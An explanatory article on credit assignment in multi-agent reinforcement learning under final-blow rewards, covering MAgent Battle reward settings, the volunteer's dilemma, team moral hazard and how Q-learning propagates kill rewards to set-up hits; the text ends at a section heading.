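# Credit assignment when only the agent that delivers the final blow is rewarded

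## What is a final-blow reward, and what does it leave unpaid?

A final-blow reward is a large reward that goes only to the agent whose attack destroys a target, no matter who did the earlier damage. It appears in several simulated team games used to study multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which computer-controlled players (agents) learn by trial and error which actions bring them reward. The rule is appealing because it rewards what the team is trying to do, which is destroy enemies. But a tough target takes many hits, and only the last one earns the large reward. Agents that learn under this rule may hold back and leave the early attacks to teammates, or finish off targets that others have weakened.

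The arithmetic is easy to follow in Battle, a game on the MAgent platform in which two armies fight on a grid. *MAgent* (2017), the paper that presented the platform, describes the game as a hybrid of cooperation and competition. The Farama Foundation's documentation page *Battle* gives the rules for the current version, MAgent2. Each agent has 10 health points, loses 2 for every hit it takes and regains 0.1 every turn. An agent can either move or attack each turn, and attacks on teammates have no effect. The default map holds 81 agents on each side. According to the Farama Foundation's *Key Concepts*, the game ends when one side has no agents left, and armies that act at random take a very long time to finish because agents regain health.

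Suppose two red agents are next to a blue enemy that stands still. The first red agent, the opener, attacks on five consecutive turns. Five hits of 2 points would kill an enemy that did not heal, but this one regains 0.1 points between hits, so it has 0.4 left after the fifth. It recovers to 0.5 before the second red agent, the finisher, attacks once and destroys it. The finisher alone collects the kill reward of 5, although the opener removed 10 of the 10.5 points of health the enemy lost.

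The team would have done better to attack together. Five agents hitting in the same turn kill the enemy with five hits, but if the hits are spread over two or more turns, the enemy heals and the team needs a sixth. Focus fire, where several agents attack one target at the same time, therefore works better under Battle's healing rule.

### The fight in the language of game theory

An agent's *policy* is its rule for choosing an action from what it observes. In Battle, an agent observes a square of 13 by 13 cells, including the positions and health of the agents inside it. One policy is to attack any enemy within reach. Another, which fits the finisher's behavior, is to attack only enemies with 2 points of health or fewer. An agent could learn this second policy because it can observe enemy health.

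An agent learns to get a high *return*, the sum of its rewards over time, with later rewards counting for less. If the rewards of successive turns are r₀, r₁, r₂, …, the return is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where γ, the *discount factor*, is a number between 0 and 1. *Mean-Field Diffuser* (2026), which trains very large groups of agents from recorded play, uses γ = 0.99 for Battle, so a reward of 5 received five turns from now adds about 4.75 to the return.

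Suppose that each attack gives a reward of −0.1, a kill gives 5, and nothing else affects the reward. An opener that fights alone and lands all six hits has a return of about 4.17, so the final-blow reward gives a solitary agent good reason to start attacking. If a teammate lands the sixth hit instead, the same five attacks leave the opener with a return of about −0.49, while the finisher's return, counted from the same starting turn, is about 4.66.

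Such a situation is a *stochastic game*. Ma, Pu and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Mean Field Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, define one by its set of states, the actions open to each of N agents, the probabilities of moving from one state to another given those actions, a reward function for each agent, and a discount factor. In the fight above, the state includes the enemy's remaining health, so an early hit can affect a later reward. Ma's team writes an agent's reward as a function of the state and its own action. Ganapathi Subramanian, Poupart and colleagues (2020), in *Multi Type Mean Field Reinforcement Learning*, let it depend on all agents' actions. A final-blow reward needs this more general form. If two agents strike an enemy with 4 points left in the same turn, and neither hit would kill it alone, the reward depends on both actions.

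A set of policies is a *Nash equilibrium*, or equilibrium for short, if no agent can raise its expected return by changing only its own policy. When there is only one fight, it is not an equilibrium for one agent to open and the other always to finish, because the opener would get a higher return, zero, by not attacking. A set of policies can be an equilibrium and still be bad for the team.

Battle is also a *mixed-motive game*, one in which the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict. The relevant conflict here is between agents in the same army. Both red agents gain from the enemy's death, since it can no longer attack them, but only one of them can get the reward of 5. People often apply the label to Battle for a different reason, which is that the two armies oppose each other while the members of each cooperate.

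### Two problems called credit assignment

Researchers use the term *credit assignment* for two problems. One is inferring which agent's action, and at which moment, produced the reward. *Distributed Reinforcement Learning for Robot Teams*, a review by Wang, Damani and colleagues (2022), uses the term in this sense. It explains that when all members of a team receive the same reward, each agent's reward depends on the joint action of the whole team. The reward therefore varies a great deal for reasons unrelated to that agent, especially early in training, when all the agents are still exploring.

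The other question is who gets rewarded for the result. *Shapley-Coop* (2025) treats credit assignment as this kind of incentive problem. It has self-interested agents built on large language models fight a boss monster together. An agent can heal teammates or use a taunt (if nobody taunts, the boss attacks the two weakest heroes), but each of these actions earns only 0.5. The paper argues that such rewards push agents to pursue their individual return at the team's expense. The agents already know what healing does, but they have little incentive to do it.

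Solving one of the two problems completely would still leave the other. If the opener had perfect knowledge of cause and effect, it would know that its five hits made the kill possible, but it would still lose 0.1 on each of them, and the finisher would still receive the 5. The incentive problem would remain, and might even get worse, because the opener would know exactly what it was giving away. If every kill instead rewarded all teammates equally, no agent would lose by letting another finish. But an agent on one side of the map would receive reward for kills on the other side, and would have to work out whether its own actions contributed to them.

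The final-blow reward solves only part of the inference problem. It identifies the last hit as a cause of the kill, because it arrives in the same turn as that hit and goes to the agent that made it. Inference remains hard for the earlier hits. If the opener also finishes the enemy, it has to trace the reward back over five turns of penalties. If a teammate finishes the enemy, the opener receives only penalties and cannot learn from its own rewards that opening was useful. The rule therefore raises both problems for the same hits.

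### What a set-up hit pays in three published settings

A set-up hit is an attack that damages a target without destroying it. Whether the attacker loses reward for it depends on small values in the reward settings, which differ among papers that use the MAgent platform.

Ma and colleagues use the starkest version. In their battle task an attack brings −0.1, a move −0.005, death −0.1 and a kill 5. They state that agents earn a positive reward only for killing, and they intend the penalties to make agents act efficiently. The MAgent2 defaults contain the same four values and add 0.2 for attacking an opponent. The question is then whether this bonus replaces the attack penalty or comes on top of it. The Farama Foundation's *Config*, which explains the platform's settings, gives the penalty's purpose as discouraging attacks on empty cells, and that might suggest that a hit on an enemy escapes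 it. But the rules page for Battle applies the penalty to "attacking anything" and specifies that rewards add up when several apply. A set-up hit therefore brings −0.1 + 0.2 − 0.005, or 0.095. (The last term is a charge for every turn, which an idle agent pays too.)

*Mean Field Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes the original platform's defaults slightly differently, with the −0.1 applying only to attacks on empty cells. A hit would then earn nearly the full 0.2, so its net reward is still positive.

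Ganapathi Subramanian's team built a battle between four armies of 72 agents, with the same health, damage and healing as Battle but much larger rewards. A hit earns 0.2, 0.3 or 0.4 and a kill earns 80, 90 or 100, depending on the target's army.

| Setting | Set-up hit | Killing hit | Moving | Dying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues | −0.1 | 4.9 | −0.005 | −0.1 |
| MAgent2 defaults (Farama Foundation) | 0.095 | 5.095 | −0.005 | −0.1 |
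| Four-army battle (Ganapathi Subramanian and colleagues) | 0.2 to 0.4 | 80 to 100, plus the hit reward | −0.01 | −1 |

The first row assumes that the attack penalty also applies to the killing hit, as it does in MAgent2, and leaves out any per-turn penalty. The third row follows the paper's statement that the −0.1 penalty is for attacking empty cells. If the penalty applied to every attack, a set-up hit would still earn 0.1 to 0.3.

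So a set-up hit loses reward in the first setting and gains a little in the second. Under the first set of values, the opener's five hits lose it 0.5 before discounting. Under the defaults they earn it 0.475, and attacking beats standing idle even if a teammate is certain to take the kill. A finding about agents that refuse to strike first, such as the one Ma and colleagues report from their own training runs, therefore cannot be assumed to apply to every experiment called Battle. *SCoUT* (2026), a method for teaching large groups of agents to communicate, still trains with the defaults, which give 0.2 for each successful attack and 5 for a kill.

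Rewarding hits still leaves the rewards uneven. Under the defaults, the finisher receives more than ten times as much for its single blow as the opener does for all five of its own. The gap is wider in the four-army battle, where the kill reward is between 250 and 400 times the hit reward, compared with 25 times under the defaults. That battle has the largest hit rewards, but it is also where an agent loses the most by missing the kill. Who strikes last matters because the published algorithm updates each agent from its own reward. It would not matter if every agent learned from its army's reward, which the paper describes as the sum of the agents' local rewards.

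A final-blow reward leaves out more than set-up hits, though those are the easiest to measure. An agent may block an enemy's retreat, or stand in front of a wounded teammate and absorb attacks, but none of the three settings rewards either action. They also list no reward for winning the battle, although Ma's team counts the side with more survivors as the winner. In the first two settings, the direct penalty for dying is small, equal to the penalty for one attack, so an agent that dies mainly loses the rewards for any kills it might have made later.

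Designers may reward only the final blow partly because it is convenient. MAgent2 lets a designer attach a reward to an event such as a kill, but the recipient must be either an agent fixed in advance or one of the agents involved in the event. A kill involves only the killer and the victim, so rewarding a teammate who hit the victim three turns earlier would take extra bookkeeping. Other games reward more than the final blow. In *MARL-BattleGrounds* (2026), a benchmark of battles between teams of five, agents earn 1 for a win and lose 1 for a defeat, with small rewards for kills, damage and healing that restores missing health. Its designers added a penalty for standing in one's own home zone after teams learned to hide there.

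### Hesitation, free-riding and kill stealing

*Hesitation* is holding back from a set-up hit that would help the team and leaving it for a teammate. A trained agent does this because its policy favours waiting, usually because waiting has brought it more reward. In the example, two hesitating red agents would stand beside an untouched enemy without striking. The enemy can attack while they wait. If it is already wounded, it also heals, recovering all the damage from one hit in twenty turns.

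An agent is *free-riding* when it benefits from its teammates' effort while avoiding its own share of the work and risk. It can do this without trying for the kill. An agent that spends the battle at the far edge of the map incurs no attack penalties and runs little risk, and it faces fewer enemies every time its teammates destroy one.

*Kill stealing* is landing the final blow on a target after others have done most of the work to weaken it. Unlike the free-rider at the edge of the map, a kill stealer makes a useful attack. Some agent had to land the sixth hit on the blue enemy, which would have gained another 0.1 points of health with every turn of delay. The opener bears the immediate loss. The team suffers later if such losses teach openers to stop attacking first.

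One agent can hesitate, free-ride and steal a kill in a single fight. It does all three if it stands beside the enemy for five turns, leaves the set-up hits to its teammate and then lands the final blow. If it had been fighting elsewhere and arrived only on the sixth turn, it would have taken the same kill without hesitating. The rewards in the two cases can be nearly identical, so a record of who got the kills is not enough to tell them apart. That also requires knowing what the agent could have done in the earlier turns.

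Players of online games complain about kill stealing, especially in games that give the experience points or loot for an enemy to whoever struck last. In Dota 2, timing the last hit on a creature is an ordinary skill. Some games have changed the rule to divide the reward by damage done, so a player who did 30% of the damage receives 30% of the experience. Accusations of kill stealing can also be unfair. A player who finishes off an enemy that is about to escape may have saved a kill the team would have lost, while the teammate who did the damage believes the kill was already certain.

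## Why would an agent wait for a teammate to strike first?

An agent waits when it expects a teammate to make the set-up hit soon enough that avoiding the penalty for hitting is worth the delay. An invented game, simpler than any of the published battles, illustrates this trade-off exactly. Two teammates stand next to an enemy that needs H more hits to die. Each turn, they simultaneously choose whether to hit or wait. Each hit carries a penalty of c for the agent that makes it, and the agent that lands the final blow receives a reward of K. If both agents hit on the turn the enemy dies, a coin toss decides which blow was the final one. The enemy does not heal or move, rewards are multiplied by the discount factor γ for each turn of delay, and an agent's policy depends only on how many hits are left.

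Setting K = 5 and c = 0.1 reproduces the main payments in Ma and colleagues' battle task.

### Working back from the kill

The value of a set-up hit depends on what happens after it, so the solution starts at the end.

With one hit left, an agent that hits alone gets K − c. If both hit, each has an even chance of the reward and expects K/2 − c. An agent that waits while its teammate hits gets nothing. As long as K/2 is larger than c, hitting is better whatever the teammate does, so both strike. Call the return that each then expects V:

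V = K/2 − c

With two hits left, the pair can kill the enemy this turn if both strike, and each again expects V. If one agent waits while its teammate strikes, one hit remains, and the waiting agent expects V a turn later. That is worth γV now, which is less than V, so both agents striking is an equilibrium here too.

With three hits left, the enemy survives the turn whatever the agents do. If at least one agent hits, one or two hits remain and both agents strike on the next turn, which is worth γV to each. An agent that hits therefore expects γV − c, whether or not its teammate also hits. An agent that waits while its teammate hits expects the full γV. So each agent wants the set-up hit to happen but prefers that its teammate make it.

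Always hitting cannot be an equilibrium for both, because either agent could save c by waiting. If γV is larger than c, never hitting cannot be one either, because either agent would gain by opening. The only equilibrium that treats the two agents alike is one in which each hits with some probability p every turn. An agent is willing to leave its choice to chance only if hitting and waiting bring the same expected return, V₃. Hitting gives

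V₃ = γV − c

Waiting gives γV if the teammate hits, and the same three-hit situation one turn later if it does not:

V₃ = pγV + (1 − p)γV₃

Solving for p gives

p = V₃(1 − γ) / (γ(V − V₃))

For K = 5, c = 0.1 and γ = 0.95, V is 2.4 and V₃ is 2.28 − 0.1 = 2.18. The probability of hitting is then (2.18 × 0.05) / (0.95 × 0.22), or about 0.52. The table adds a more patient pair and a pair with a higher cost.

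| Cost of a hit (c) | Discount factor (γ) | V | V₃ | Chance that an agent hits (p) | Chance that neither hits | Average idle turns before the first hit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 2.4 | 2.18 | 0.52 | 0.23 | 0.3 |
| 0.1 | 0.99 | 2.4 | 2.276 | 0.19 | 0.66 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 0.95 | 1.5 | 0.425 | 0.02 | 0.96 | 23 |

A lone agent would attack immediately in all three cases. Even with a penalty of 1, three hits on consecutive turns would earn it a return of about 1.66. When it has a teammate who can share the work, 23 turns pass on average before either of them strikes.

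These figures assume that both agents strike when two hits are left, which is the best outcome for the pair. But an agent that strikes alone at that stage loses c and still has to compete for the final blow on the next turn. If each agent doubts that the other will strike, both may hesitate at this stage too. For K = 5 and γ = 0.95, additional equilibria with this hesitation appear once c exceeds about 0.31. In one at c = 1, each agent strikes with a probability of only about 0.02. The threshold is lower for more patient agents. It falls to about 0.07 at γ = 0.99, so c = 0.1 is enough. The table therefore describes agents that coordinate well near the kill, and real agents might hesitate more.

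### Patience, danger and distance from the kill

Raising the discount factor γ from 0.95 to 0.99, the value *Mean-Field Diffuser* uses for Battle, cuts the chance of a hit from 0.52 to 0.19. An idle turn reduces the agent's expected reward by only 1% at 0.99, compared with 5% at 0.95, so even a small chance that the teammate will strike first makes waiting worthwhile.

The longer wait reduces the two agents' own returns only slightly. In the random equilibrium, each expects γV − c, the same as it would get by always opening. If one agent opened and the other waited, their combined return would be 2γV − c, so leaving the choice to chance lowers their combined return by c, however patient they are. The wider team could lose much more, because in Battle the enemy heals during the delay and can attack teammates whose losses are not counted in these two agents' rewards.

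An arrangement in which one agent always opens is also an equilibrium. With c = 0.1 and γ = 0.95, the opener expects 2.18 and its teammate 2.28. The opener cannot gain by waiting, because its teammate will never open and it would face the same choice a turn later. Unlike the opener in the earlier example, which lands five hits and always loses the kill, this one has an even chance at the final blow. It does no worse than in the random equilibrium, and its teammate does better by c. But there are two such equilibria, one for each opener, and the agents need some shared experience or signal to settle on one.

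The value of c can reach 1, as in the third row of the table, even though no published setting discussed so far has an attack penalty of 1. This is because c also includes the risk of moving in to strike, since the agent may be killed and lose everything it would have earned later. Suppose striking first adds a 20% chance of death, and the agent expects later rewards worth 4.5. The expected loss is 0.9, which together with the attack penalty brings c to about 1.

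The killing blow usually carries less of this risk, because a dead enemy cannot strike back. If a set-up hit lowers an agent's reward by 1 but a hit on the killing turn lowers it by only 0.1, the chance of opening at γ = 0.95 is about 0.06 instead of 0.02. The agents are still very reluctant to open, because the riskier set-up hit earns nothing by itself, while the safer killing blow might earn 5.

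Danger increases waiting only if it falls on the agent that attacks. If an enemy strikes both teammates whether or not they attack, waiting exposes them to more damage, so they wait less. For the patient pair with c = 0.1, a loss of 0.05 per agent on every turn the enemy survives raises their chance of opening from 0.19 to 0.42. Whether agents hesitate therefore depends on how much safer they are when they hold back, so a designer cannot predict it from the enemy's strength alone.

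Striking first is worth less when more hits are left, because the reward is discounted more heavily and more penalized hits come before it. With c = 0.5 and γ = 0.95, striking first is worth 1.4 to an agent with three hits left, 0.83 with five and 0.29 with seven. With nine left, the value is negative, so neither agent starts.

Whether an agent waits also depends on whether a second hit in the same turn is useful. If four hits are left and both agents strike, only two are left next turn, so an agent that holds back delays the finish by a turn. Both striking can then be an equilibrium. If three or five are left, the pair can finish just as soon with one hit this turn as with two, and each agent can hope that the other will strike. This odd-even pattern is specific to two agents that do equal damage. More generally, agents hesitate when the team needs one more hit and any of several agents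 could provide it.

### More teammates

Extra teammates can remove the problem or make it worse. If N agents can reach an enemy that will die in N hits or fewer, they can kill it by all striking at once. Each then has a 1 in N chance of landing the final blow and an expected payoff of K/N − c. For example, five agents don't need to wait to attack an enemy with three hits left, although two of their hits are wasted.

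The difficulty returns when N + 1 hits are left. The enemy cannot die this turn, but a single hit by anyone prepares a kill for the next. Let V stand for K/N − c, and let V₃ now stand for the return at this stage, which is again γV − c. An agent is indifferent between hitting and waiting when

1 − p = [c / (γ(V − V₃))]^(1/(N − 1))

For two agents, this gives the same answer as before. For five agents with K = 5, c = 0.1 and γ = 0.95, each agent hits with a probability of about 0.08. The chance that nobody hits on a given turn is 0.67, compared with 0.23 for two agents.

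Part of this increase comes from dividing one reward among more contenders, and part comes from having more teammates to rely on. To separate the two effects, suppose the designer raises K to 12.5, so that each of the five agents still expects 2.4 at the kill. Each agent now hits with probability 0.17, and the chance that nobody does is 0.40. So the larger group hesitates more even when each agent expects the same amount from the kill.

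### The volunteer's dilemma

*Volunteer's Dilemma* (Diekmann, 1985) describes a game in which one volunteer is enough to provide something the whole group wants. Everyone would rather leave the task to someone else, but if nobody volunteers, everyone loses. A player therefore does best by volunteering if nobody else will, and by holding back otherwise. Diekmann compared the result with the diffusion of responsibility that psychologists had observed among bystanders in emergencies.

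Diekmann (1993) gives the mathematics in *Cooperation in an Asymmetric Volunteer's Dilemma Game*. Each of N players receives a benefit B if anyone volunteers, and volunteering has a cost C. A volunteer therefore gets B − C, a free-rider gets B if somebody else volunteers, and everyone gets 0 if nobody does. In the equilibrium where all players use the same policy, each declines to volunteer with probability (C/B)^(1/(N − 1)).

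This is the formula above for the chance of waiting, with c as the cost and γ(V − V₃) as the benefit. The benefit is how much more it is worth to have the enemy ready for the kill next turn than to face the same standoff again. The expected return is also low in both games. A player in Diekmann's game expects only the B − C it could guarantee by volunteering, and an agent in the three-hit game expects only the γV − c it would get by always opening.

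The volunteer's dilemma explains why an agent might hesitate to open even when it has the same chance at the final blow as its teammates. It does not describe cases where a set-up hit leaves the opener dead, out of reach or too slow to join the next attack. The opener then has no share in the benefit, so its return from opening is −c and it will not open at all.

Diekmann's game also takes place only once, whereas two red agents can wait again next turn. Economists call this kind of contest a war of attrition. *The War of Attrition in Continuous Time with Complete Information* analyses two players who each choose when to give in. Giving in later brings a lower return, but at any moment a player does better if the other gives in first. Morath (2011) applies this model to dragon-slaying, where the group needs one volunteer and everyone prefers that it be somebody else. In *Dynamic Volunteer's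 Dilemmas over a Finite Horizon*, Otsubo and Rapoport (2008) give players a limited number of turns to volunteer and payoffs that fall over time. They construct both equal and unequal equilibria, as in the three-hit game.

Evidence on whether people behave as the theory predicts is mixed, especially on the effect of group size. The theory predicts that in a larger group, each member is less likely to volunteer and it is more likely that nobody does. According to *Fact-Finding in Social Networks* (2025), experiments support the first prediction but typically do not find the predicted decline in the group's success.

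Diekmann's own data, from 301 students in Mannheim, show how that can happen. Volunteers gave up half the benefit. In pairs, 39% of students chose to free-ride, against a predicted 50%, and in groups of five, 72% did, against a predicted 84%. If groups formed at random from people who free-ride at the observed rates, about 85% of pairs and 81% of groups of five would have at least one volunteer. The theory predicts a much steeper fall, from 75% to 58%.

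Larger experiments also complicate the individual prediction. Kopányi-Peuker (2018), in *Yes, I'll do it*, tested groups of 3 to about 100 people and found that willingness to volunteer did not consistently rise or fall as groups grew. A higher cost of volunteering reduced willingness only in the smallest groups.

The random equilibrium does worst when the agents' penalties for hitting are unequal. Suppose the three-hit game pairs a healthy agent, whose penalty is 0.1 per hit, with a wounded one, whose penalty is 1. At γ = 0.95, the formula gives the healthy agent a 0.02 probability of opening and the wounded one a 0.52 probability. This happens because each agent's probability has to keep the other indifferent between hitting and waiting. The wounded agent has much to gain by waiting, so it is willing to hit only if its healthy teammate almost never does.

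Diekmann tested this odd prediction. In one condition the benefit was 100, and volunteering cost one player 20 and the other 80. The theory predicted that 80% of the low-cost players and 20% of the high-cost players would free-ride. The actual figures were 16% and 93%. People seem to have used the difference in cost to judge who should act, which brought them close to the equilibrium in which the low-cost player always volunteers. The pattern was less clear in groups of five. For a team of agents, this suggests that differences in health or position could help settle who strikes first, but only if the agents' policies learn to respond to these differences in the same way.

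People may also volunteer for reasons other than their payments. In *Let Me, or Let George?*, Bergstrom, Garratt and Leo (2017) gave everyone in a group a $10 bonus except one unlucky member. Anyone could volunteer to give up a small amount to help that person, and only the first volunteer paid. Participants had 30 seconds to volunteer and did not learn whether someone else already had.

Between 15% and 36% of people volunteered at the first possible moment, depending on the cost and on whether the group would learn who had paid. Bergstrom and colleagues infer that these people wanted to be the one who helped. Others preferred to pay only if nobody else would. When volunteers stayed anonymous, raising the cost from $1 to $4 reduced the share who volunteered immediately from 22% to 15%. It also raised the estimated share who would not help even if they were the only possible volunteer from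 21% to 40%.

In Bergstrom's account, a person is eager to act when the satisfaction of acting at least equals the cost. An agent trained on a final-blow reward has no such satisfaction unless the designer adds something like it. The default hit bonus in MAgent2 does this by making c negative, so each agent in the three-hit game does best to hit at once. A large enough risk of dying would still make agents hesitate.

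### Projects that people build together

Wearing down a target also resembles a joint project, in which each contribution brings completion closer. In *Joint Projects without Commitment*, Admati and Perry (1991) found that partners who take turns contributing and cannot recover what they put in may fail to complete a project even when its total benefit exceeds its cost.

The three-hit game fails in the same way when the cost per hit, c, is high. With K = 5, γ = 0.95 and c = 1.3, an agent that opens expects 1.14 from the later fight, less than the 1.3 cost of the first hit, so neither agent opens. Yet the pair would gain 0.98 in total if one of them did. A lone agent would attack this enemy and expect a return of about 0.80. With a teammate present, an agent doesn't open because it would bear the cost of the first hit alone but expects to share the final reward.

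In Admati and Perry's model, the outcome becomes efficient if partners pay only when their combined pledges cover the whole cost. An attack in Battle is penalized immediately, and the agent does not get the penalty back if the enemy survives, so an attack does not work like a pledge. Focus fire by enough agents to kill the enemy in one turn comes closest to a pledge, but it still requires every agent to expect the others to strike.

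A team may also need several early contributors. *Dynamic Collective Action and the Power of Large Numbers* (Battaglini and Palfrey, 2024) models a group that succeeds only if a minimum number of members take part, where each member knows only their own cost. Members have a reason to delay to see who else commits. An agent in a battle may similarly wait to see whether enough teammates join an attack before exposing itself. This motive is absent from the three-hit game, because both agents know everything relevant except the other's choice on the current turn.

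In most of these models, everyone benefits when the group succeeds, unlike under a final-blow reward. *Re-incentivizing Discovery* (Banerjee, Goel and Krishnaswamy, 2016) uses a closer payment rule. It models researchers who solve the steps of a large problem and choose when to publish each solution, with the reward for a step going to whoever publishes it first. If only the last step carries a reward, every researcher does best to keep earlier solutions secret. For n equally able researchers facing m steps in sequence, with m large enough relative to n, the expected time to finish is m/n if they share each solution at once, but it grows in proportion to m if they all keep their progress private. Secrecy therefore removes most of the advantage of having many researchers.

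Damage to an enemy is a harder case than research because an agent cannot hide the damage it has done. A researcher can keep a solved step secret and use it to reach the next one, and so still has a reason to do the early work. But any teammate within reach can finish off a wounded enemy, so an agent that does not want to help its rivals get the kill has to hold back its own attack.

Paying only the winner can make people work too long rather than hold back. *Sharing Credit for Joint Research* (Wu, 2023) models agents who decide how much effort to put into finding a breakthrough that may not exist. If agents benefit too much from someone else's discovery, everyone works too little and gives up too early. If someone else's discovery leaves them worse off, everyone keeps working on unpromising research for too long, for fear of being beaten to it. Both winner-take-all payment and equal sharing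 are inefficient in this model. The efficient contract gives the losers just enough to make losing worth as much as the ordinary work they gave up to do research.

A reward for the winner alone can produce a race or a standoff, depending on whether an agent's next effort could win it. In Wu's model, any moment of effort can produce a breakthrough, if one is possible at all, so the agents race. A set-up hit has no chance of being the final blow, so each agent waits for a teammate to make it. In the three-hit game, the agents hesitate with three hits left and then race for the kill. With one hit left, they both strike although one blow would do, so the extra hit is wasted. A final-blow reward can therefore cause too little effort at the start of a fight and too much at the end.

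The classic result on sharing a team's output is from *Moral Hazard in Teams* (Holmstrom, 1982), and *Moral hazard in teams* (Border, 2004) gives a detailed proof. Suppose effort is costly and nobody can observe what each member did, so pay can depend only on the team's total output. Effort is efficient when each member works until the last bit of effort costs exactly what it adds to output. A member will choose that level only if their pay rises by the full value of the extra output. But the team has only that value to distribute, so it cannot give all of it to every member. No rule that divides the output exactly among two or more members can make efficient effort an equilibrium.

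This theorem applies more directly to splitting a kill reward among teammates than to giving it all to the last attacker, since a final-blow reward depends on who did what. Its assumptions are also easy to avoid in a simulation. Border shows that efficient effort is possible if the team can leave some of its output undistributed. Each member receives a bonus that more than compensates for their effort if output reaches the efficient level, and nothing if it falls short. Holmstrom saw this as a reason for firms to have an outside party who administers pay that does not add up to the team's output. The designer of a training environment is already such a party, and can record every hit and does not have to make the rewards for a kill add up to 5.

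## What does learning by trial and error add to the problem?

The two agents in the three-hit game know what every hit is worth, but a trained agent has to estimate this from the rewards it receives. Its estimates can lead it to refuse fights that would raise its return. This problem adds to the equilibrium reasons for waiting.

### How the kill reward reaches the first hit

Q-learning is a common way to learn such estimates. The agent keeps a number Q(S, A) for each state S and action A, which estimates the return from taking that action and acting well afterwards. Gerstgrasser, Danino and Keren (2023), in *Selectively Sharing Experiences Improves Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, give the rule for updating it after each turn:

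Q(S, A) ← Q(S, A) + α[R + γ max Q(S′, a′) − Q(S, A)]

R is the reward the agent has just received, S′ is the next state, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available there. The learning rate α sets how far the estimate moves. Only the killing hit has a large R. An earlier hit can gain value only through the estimate for the next state, so the kill reward moves back one hit at a time.

Suppose a lone agent faces an enemy that needs five hits and does not heal. The kill reward is 5, each attack carries a penalty of 0.1, γ is 0.99 and α is 0.5. All estimates start at zero and the agent makes every hit. The table gives its estimated return from attacking.

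| Fights completed | 5 hits left | 4 hits left | 3 hits left | 2 hits left | 1 hit left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.05 | −0.05 | −0.05 | −0.05 | 2.45 |
| 2 | −0.08 | −0.08 | −0.08 | 1.14 | 3.68 |
| 3 | −0.09 | −0.09 | 0.48 | 2.34 | 4.29 |
| 4 | −0.09 | 0.14 | 1.35 | 3.24 | 4.59 |
| 5 | −0.03 | 0.69 | 2.23 | 3.84 | 4.75 |
| 6 | 0.28 | 1.40 | 2.97 | 4.22 | 4.82 |

The estimate for the opening hit stays below zero until the sixth fight. Waiting, which this agent has not tried, still has its starting estimate of zero. An agent that always chose the action with the highest estimate would therefore never reach the sixth fight. Q-learning agents usually avoid this by choosing a random action on a small share of turns. With enough fights, the estimate for opening rises to 4.31.

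Now suppose a teammate always lands the fifth hit. The enemy disappears after the opener's fourth hit, and the opener receives nothing. The opener's estimate for an enemy with one hit left never rises, so no value passes back to the hits that lead there. Its estimates for the four set-up hits settle at −0.1, below the value of zero for waiting.

The finisher's reward teaches it to wait. Its single hit earns 4.9, so waiting with two hits left is worth 0.99 × 4.9, or 4.85, and waiting beside an untouched enemy is worth 4.71. That is more than the 4.31 it would get by doing all the work itself. The other agent learns that opening is useless, and each agent is right as long as the other keeps its policy.

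Many experiments replace the table of estimates with a neural network, called a deep Q-network or DQN, and train it repeatedly on stored turns from past games. The reward can then travel back in fewer fights, but it still has to travel. *RUDDER* (2018), which presents a method for delayed rewards, explains that delay worsens the bias of estimates built on other estimates. It also adds to the random variation in methods that wait for the actual return. (RUDDER's remedy is to move the reward to earlier actions.)

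### How many kills an opener can afford to lose

Most openers will lose some kills and keep others. Suppose an agent expects to make all five hits, at a total cost of 0.5, and a teammate takes the kill in a fraction q of its fights. Its average gain per fight is

5(1 − q) − 0.5

This is positive unless q exceeds 0.9, so the agent comes out ahead unless teammates take the kill more than nine times in ten. The details barely change this limit. If losing the kill also spares the agent its fifth attack, the limit rises to 0.92, and if healing forces a sixth hit, it returns to about 0.90.

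In Battle, an agent can attack only the eight squares around it, so at most eight agents can reach the same enemy. An opener that landed all the earlier hits and then had the same chance as seven rivals of landing the final blow would get one kill in eight, or 12.5%, which is still above the 10% it needs.

An attack cost of 0.1 is therefore a weak reason to hold back. The calculation compares fighting with never fighting, and an agent might do better by letting a teammate attack first. But in the three-hit game, the incentive to wait delayed the first hit by only about two turns at this cost, provided the agents coordinated well near the kill. If trained agents never attack first, danger or failed learning must explain much of their reluctance.

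Danger can sharply raise the share of kills an agent needs to break even. If a kill takes five hits and earns a reward of 5, that share equals the agent's loss per hit. If the risk of dying raises that loss from 0.1 to 0.5, the agent needs half the kills instead of a tenth.

### Early experience is misleading

An untrained agent acts more or less at random. Battle offers 21 actions (12 moves, eight attacks and doing nothing), so a random agent hits a particular neighbour on one turn in 21. This deals about 0.095 points of damage per turn, slightly less than the 0.1 the enemy regains, so a single random attacker makes no progress on average. Its chance of landing six hits in a row is about one in 86 million.

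Early kills will therefore come mostly from crowds, where the agent that receives the reward of 5 may have made only one or two of the hits. Agents practice finishing off a target before they practice fighting one from start to finish. Unless hits carry a bonus, the many attacks that don't lead to a kill lower the estimated value of attacking.

Gerstgrasser's team found that sharing rare experiences helps agents learn. The researchers trained one army in Battle against pretrained opponents. In one version, each agent learned alone. In another, each agent also sent its teammates the few experiences that differed most from its own estimates, as a first kill would. After 150,000 training steps, the army's total reward was −19.0 without sharing and 5.5 with it. Sharing all experiences, or a random selection, brought no significant improvement.

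Sharing the experience of a kill could also restore the link between set-up hits and the reward for the kill. Once an opener has learned from a finisher's experience that a nearly dead enemy is worth 4.9, its own set-up hits lead to a state it values highly. That estimate is too optimistic if teammates keep taking the kill, but it gets the opener to attack. We can't tell from the experiment whether this happened, because a team's total reward doesn't show who opened.

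Early experience is worse when an agent's attacks can kill it. In Pommerman, a game based on Bomberman, agents fight with bombs that explode after ten turns and can kill the agent that placed them. Gao, Kartal and colleagues (2019) calculated in *On Hard Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* that an agent moving at random from a typical starting position has about a 40% chance of dying from its own bomb. If it has to place eight bombs to reach an enemy, its chance of surviving them all is under 2%.

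Gao's team then trained agents with PPO, an algorithm that adjusts the policy directly. Over 5,000 rounds of 80 games, the agents never beat opponents that stood still. They did learn once the researchers blocked moves that led to certain death. According to *Action Guidance with MCTS for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), learning algorithms in Pommerman commonly produce agents that never place bombs. Attacking is deadly for an unskilled agent, but an agent that avoids bombs doesn't get the practice that would make attacking safer.

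### Teammates that change and networks that they share

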